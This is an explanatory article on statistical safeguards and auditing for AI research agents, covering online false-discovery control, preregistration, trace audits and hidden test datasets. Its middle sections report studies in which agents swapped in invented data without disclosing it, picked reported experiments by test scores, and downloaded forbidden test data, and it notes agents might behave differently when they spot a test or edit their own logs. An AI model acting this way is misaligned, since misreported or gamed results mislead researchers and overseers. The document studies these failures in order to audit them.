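POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. If most of an agent's hypotheses are false, many of the accepted ones can still be false, as in the earlier example with 1,000 genes. A harness that handles a stream of claims must therefore also limit the error rate across all of them. It cannot use the usual corrections for multiple testing, because it has to accept or reject each claim before the total number of claims is known.

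Online control of the false discovery rate is designed for this situation. Sargsyan uses a method called LORD, which spends part of a budget on each test and earns some back with each discovery. The p-value threshold for test number t is

αₜ = γₜ × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋τ

Here α is the desired false discovery rate and W₀ is the starting budget. The γ values are fixed, shrinking shares that add up to at most 1, and the sum covers every earlier discovery, each made at some test number τ. An example with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005 shows the effect:

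| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The second result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails here. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, this system kept the false discovery rate near 1%, while a fixed threshold of 0.05 led to a rate of 41%.

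Stricter thresholds require more null runs. To pass the first threshold in the table, a permutation p-value needs more than 3,700 null datasets. That is practical for a fast program, but would cost over $6,000 if each dataset needed a new agent session. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) covers online methods that accept e-values, so a harness could enter POPPER's e-value for each hypothesis directly into an online FDR budget.

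LORD also requires that the p-values of false hypotheses be independent of earlier results. An agent breaks this condition if it chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result and tests that hypothesis on the same held-out data. Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own portion of the held-out data, which solves the problem but uses up data quickly. With 10,000 records and 2,000 hypotheses, each test would have five records.

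Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed an alternative, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. If its values on the training and held-out data are close, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out value with random noise added.

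Suppose an agent's classifier is 97% accurate on the training data and 50% accurate on the held-out data. The algorithm might add noise to the held-out result and return 52%. The agent learns that the classifier does not work, but it learns too little about the held-out records to fit the next classifier to them. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, provided the agent does not overfit too often. This guarantee assumes that the records are independent draws from one population, and the added noise can hide small effects.

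### Committing in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It works because nobody can try out an analysis on data that do not exist. An agent usually works on existing data and can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, so a user could run them first and then register the most favourable one. A harness can give better evidence of whether the plan came before the analysis if it controls access to the data and records when it locked the plan, as CONFIRM does.

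Experiments on AI agents have the same weakness, because researchers can rerun a model at will. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

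Vaccaro proposes a registration form that records the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for excluding responses. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can adapt the study to early results if they registered a rule for it, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a good result. Dishonest researchers could still lie about their earlier attempts, but they would risk being caught.

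For studies in which a language model labels the data, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that does not exist yet. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a list of eligible future models, and runs the study on the first eligible model to come out. In their sample, the median wait was about ten days.

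They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a successful hack if it reached 3% on the first question or 53% on the second. The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks (74%) on the first question and 32 of 44 (73%) on the second. They also preregistered a test, in which 6 of 7 hacks failed on the next model.

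About 12% of all valid results on the first question and 24% on the second reached the threshold. A hack succeeded on the next model 26% of the time on the first question, about twice as often as an average configuration, and 27% of the time on the second, hardly more often than average. The protocol removed most or all of the benefit of searching. Many of the remaining false positives on the second question probably reflect the low threshold, since random guessing on 100 pairs of days would reach 53% accuracy about 31% of the time.

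For an agent that analyses a fixed table of numbers, held-out data offer better protection than waiting for a new model. If the search exploited a chance pattern in the data, a new model would find it again in the same data.

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which a claim from existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable package with each paper and encourage reviewers to use agents to try to refute its main claim. Fa and Culjak see POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but object that it only reanalyses existing data. They want agents to design new experiments as well, and would treat any claim without experimental confirmation as a hypothesis.

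An agent that tries to refute a claim also needs controls. In the vitamin D example, the agent told to find no link found none. A reviewer's agent with similar instructions could probably appear to refute many true claims. Journals could measure this by giving the agent datasets with planted effects and counting how often it rejects those effects.

### Cost, exploration and the choice of null

The compute a gate needs depends mostly on whether the harness reruns a program or an agent. In either case, the harness can save runs by stopping early. In the motif gate, a claim fails as soon as ten null datasets of one kind match its score, so a claim no better than typical noise would fail after about 20 runs instead of 199. The harness could also reserve the full procedure for claims that someone intends to publish or act on.

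Strict rules may also discourage the exploration that leads to unexpected findings. Buja and colleagues call this danger "missed discovery", where an analyst runs the planned test correctly and never notices that the data contain something else. A gate can let an agent explore freely and restrict only what it reports as confirmed. CONFIRM's loosest standard, meant for exploration, requires only the correction for multiple tests and the check for measured confounders. Vaccaro likewise accepts unplanned findings if researchers label them as exploratory. The harness should attach that label itself, because an agent might leave it out of a summary.

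A fixed null model can be wrong for the question. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes that some null models are naive or obviously false, and that having to choose one gives the analyst another degree of freedom. The choice of null model made a large difference in Fulcher and colleagues' analyses of brain maps. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) notes that the analyst must specify the null model before using a lineup, which at least prevents choosing it based on the result.

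A harness can allow some flexibility without giving up that protection. The agent could propose and justify a different null model before it sees any results, and the harness could run both models and report both ranks. For some questions, such as why a particular bank failed, there may be no sensible way to generate null data. The harness should then release the claim with a note that no control was possible, rather than produce a p-value from an unsuitable shuffle.

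## Checking that controls were run and were sound

A gate in the harness protects readers only if they can confirm that it worked. If a laboratory writes that its result beat 199 shuffled datasets, a journal editor or drug regulator cannot check the claim from that sentence alone. An auditor must answer four questions, and each needs different records.

| Question | Records | What the auditor does |
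|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run the control? | Code, data hashes and random seeds | Remakes the null datasets and repeats the run |
| Did the control cover the whole pipeline? | The full trace | Looks for choices that used the labels before the shuffling |
| Did the null model suit the data? | The null datasets and the reason for choosing them | Compares their properties with those of the real data |
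| Did the report include every run? | A count of the analyses tried | Compares the count with the report |

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same code and seed produce the same shuffles. A file's hash changes if anyone edits the file. With the seeds and the hashes of the data files, an auditor can recreate each shuffled dataset and confirm that it is the one the agent used.

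The final script can't show whether the control covered the whole pipeline. If an agent made the mistake in the textbook example with 5,000 noise predictors, its script would still run and the output would match the report. Only the trace, which records the agent's code, outputs and reasoning in order, would show that the agent chose the predictors before it shuffled anything.

Deciding whether the null model was suitable takes some judgement. In the earlier example with repeated measurements, an auditor can easily see that the code shuffled the readings individually, but has to know that the readings came from only ten mice to recognise this as a mistake.

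The trace of a single session cannot show whether the report included every run. A user could run an agent 20 times, submit the best report, and provide a complete trace of that session that shows no problems. The number of runs therefore has to come from a log of every session that opened the dataset. The harness or the data's owner should keep this log, because an agent could edit its own.

### Flaws that the paper does not reveal

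Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a machine learning project and write the paper without human help. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which the system has to develop a method that learns a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". They then designed a separate experiment for each of four flaws.

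In a test for cherry-picked benchmarks, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed in random order under meaningless names. Each dataset came with an invented best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory's choices depended little on difficulty, and it took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it saw the scores and 18% when it did not.

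The paper tested for data leakage, which here means training on the test data, by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method without leakage can then score at most about 80% or 70%. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs slightly exceeded the limit. Five of The AI Scientist v2's runs also exceeded it, three of them by scoring 100%. The code showed that neither system had looked at the test data. They had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with invented data, and the papers they wrote often did not mention it. Another Agent Laboratory run also used invented data but scored 66%, so the test did not detect it. Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a later talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper's results do not support this.

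The third experiment tested whether the systems report whichever measure looks better. The researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many shapes and the other to items with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently chose the higher measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own instead.

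The last experiment, which produced the clearest evidence of a flaw, tested whether the systems use test results to decide which experiment to report. From each of 20 projects per system, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept the same preferences.

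| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

For each flaw, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For data leakage, accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. This fits Miao and colleagues' experiment, where reviewers who saw only summaries approved most of the analyses on both sides of a question.

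Even with full records, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten has a given flaw, the auditor would correctly flag 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so a person would have to check each flag before acting on it. The researchers inserted some of the flaws themselves, and natural ones may be harder to spot.

### Records that an auditor can use

Newer auditors do better, especially with well-organised records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves a checkpoint after every step and links each result to its code. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that were correct. The auditor scored 0.965 with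 the records and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones when it had only the report.

The same auditor did less well on the records of two other systems, even though these usually contained the evidence. In one case, a report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered over several experiments. In another, a report gave a figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught the error because the correct value was in a separate file.

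Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted in a paper. The four who had the full records and an AI auditor to question found 3.5 errors on average, while the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. The gap is large, though the groups were tiny. One of these audits also found a real problem. The research agent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it, so the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the work with stricter access controls.

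Claims linked to evidence can still be wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness designed to make these links, yet 3.6–16.7% of the audited claims did not match their sources, code or experiments.

### A map of the choices

Hundreds of traces are too many to read in full. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) condenses many analyses of one question into a map of the choices behind them. The paper tests this on the question about football referees and red cards, using 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses and 19 analyses by human teams.

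A language model first marks the lines of each script that involve a decision and links them to the matching passages in the report. It then merges decisions that have the same effect into "options" and groups rival options into "forks". Two options are rivals if a competent analyst could not sensibly do both in the same script. For example, leaving out players whose skin tone is unknown and estimating the missing values are rival options at one fork.

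The map has 777 options at 317 forks, but most analyses never reach most of the forks. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculate the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / Σ (share of analyses choosing each option)²

A fork's effective number is 2 when analyses split evenly between two options, and 1.2 when they split 90% to 10%. Seventeen forks are "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reach them and their effective number is above 1.5. In the researchers' statistical model, the method of estimating standard errors was the strongest predictor of whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. The agents were not assigned their choices at random, so this does not prove that the method changed the conclusions.

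About 7–9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the report. That figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading. The common forks are more reliable. When the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses appeared again. The rare forks varied, and the total number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317 on identical input.

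The viewer shows which forks matter to the outcome but hides which option raises or lowers the result, so that people can't use the map to find a path to the answer they want. Balaji and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether the map helps reviewers find errors. The map is also based on final scripts and reports, so it would miss any analysis that the agent tried and then deleted without mention.

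### Hidden tests in ordinary work

An auditor can also test an agent without reading its records, by secretly adding datasets with known answers to its ordinary work. Physicists tested themselves this way in September 2010, when a small team moved the mirrors of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, without telling their colleagues, to imitate the signal of two merging objects. The other researchers knew that a "blind injection" was possible, but not when it would happen. They found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper, then learned in March 2011 that it was artificial.

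The injection was a positive control for the whole organisation, including its people and procedures. LIGO's analysts use a separate negative control to measure false alarms. They shift the data from one detector by longer than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the sites, so any remaining match must be a coincidence.

Whoever audits an agent needs both kinds of test. Both must look like real work, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

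If an agent reports false findings on 10% of null datasets, the chance of seeing at least one in n tests is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

An agent with a 10% false positive rate has a 95% chance of reporting at least one false finding across 29 null datasets. If an agent reports none, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 10%. But one false finding in 29 is weak evidence of a problem, because an agent with the accepted rate of 5% would produce at least one 77% of the time.

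Telling a true rate of 10% from one of 5% takes many more tests. With 200 null datasets, the auditor could fail any agent that reports 16 or more false findings. An agent with a true rate of 10% would fail about 86% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% about 4%. The 200 tests would cost about $336 at Miao and colleagues' price. Smaller users could pool their results, as long as they use the same agent for similar tasks.

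The null datasets must really be null. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports that an AI auditor objected to 12 of 74 research results that were meant to be correct. Eight of the 12 objections were right, because Dong had introduced errors when preparing the items. The auditor should therefore read each apparent false finding before counting it as false. As at LIGO, someone must also keep a list of the hidden tests and reveal them before anyone publishes or acts on a result.

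### Running the analysis again

Rerunning the same code on the same data with the same seeds should reproduce the reported numbers. If it does, the numbers came from that code, but the rerun will also have repeated any mistakes in the code.

Rerunning the shuffles with new seeds can reveal whether the agent tried several seeds and kept the best result. Suppose an analysis has a p-value of 0.06 when the number of shuffles is very large. With only 199 shuffles, about 24% of seeds will give a p-value of 0.05 or lower by chance, so an agent that tries ten seeds has a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor runs 9,999 new shuffles, the p-value will almost certainly be between 0.05 and 0.07, which is too high to support a claim of significance at the 0.05 level.

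A stronger check is to give the original question and data to a new agent session, which has to make every choice again. If the two analyses disagree, the conclusion depends on choices the report may not have explained, although the first analysis may still be right.

Simpler checks can miss errors that rerunning the code would catch. In one of Dong's experiments, software checked whether every number in a report matched its source file and log. It flagged all 49 reports with an inconsistency, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct value from the code. Rerunning is more direct, but in Dong's study it missed four faults where the correct result was so close to zero that the change fell within the allowed tolerance.

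### When the auditor shares the analyst's errors

Two auditors that each miss 30% of flaws will both miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 30% if they have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots are a danger with language models, which learn from much the same literature. For example, an agent that uses the whole genome as its background set is following common practice, so an auditor trained on the same papers may not flag it.

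It is unclear whether using an auditor from a different company helps. Dong asked two models to find errors in programs that a Claude model had written. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra rejected 30% of the faulty programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected about 4%, but Terra also rejected more of the correct programs (16% against 3%). When Dong counted every criticism, not only those serious enough to block a program, Claude flagged more of the faulty programs (59% against 35%) and more of the correct ones (34% against 19%). The two models also ran with different settings. Much of the gap in rejections therefore seems to reflect how severely each model grades errors rather than how well it detects them.

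AI auditors miss some problems because they read the data instead of calculating from it. Dong gave the AI auditor tables of 120 rows each. In 20 of the tables, the values of the target column had been shuffled, and the auditor flagged none of them. It also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows. An auditor that only reads the files might therefore fail to notice that an agent's "real" dataset was shuffled, or that its "shuffled" one was not. Comparing hashes and recomputing correlations would reveal both errors without relying on a model's impression.

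### Who audits, and at what cost

The company that sells an agent has the easiest access to its logs but the most to lose from a bad result. A journal has less conflict of interest, but it sees only the finished work and cannot know how many sessions came before. The institution that holds the data can count them more easily, since every analysis has to go through it. It would be sensible for the data's owner to keep the log, an outside group to design the hidden tests, and the journal to ask for both the log and the test results.

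Privacy limits what an auditor can see. Traces of medical analyses may contain patients' records, because agents often print rows of data to inspect them. A hospital could keep the data and traces on its own computers, run the auditor's code there, and release only the scores, hashes and counts. The auditor would then have to trust the hospital to run the code unchanged, or send someone to watch.

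Auditing an analysis can cost more than producing it. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on mapping 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each, which is more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid to produce one. Random selection reduces the cost. If a journal audits one submission in ten, a laboratory that submits ten flawed reports has a 65% chance of having at least one audited. Random audits require laboratories to keep records of all their work, including analyses that are never audited. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing the full reasoning, data and code at least temporarily.

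### What institutions require

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. When they wrote, reviewers mainly judged the final paper and sometimes the code. As of late 2026, few institutions appear to have gone as far as they recommend.

Some of the new rules cover how a paper is written rather than how its data were analyzed. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, requires papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. A researcher could follow this rule and still write up an AI analysis that nobody had checked.

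The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It asks the company to do the following:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the AI model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
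4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The plan should explain how the company kept the test data independent of the development data, give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and describe how the company checked the code. These details help guard against leakage and selective reporting. But steps 4 to 7, which describe the evidence to provide, do not mention negative controls or the number of analyses the company tried. They also seem to be written for a fixed model with training and test data, so they are a poor fit for an agent that writes new code for every question.

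The guidance is not binding and excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover an agent that searches DNA for possible drug targets. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. These include matching the level of scrutiny to the risk and following current standards, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

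A company could still include a negative control in its plan, since the FDA says its list of activities is incomplete and encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early. For a high-risk use, the FDA could ask for the agent's false positive rate on null versions of the trial data and its detection rate for a planted effect.
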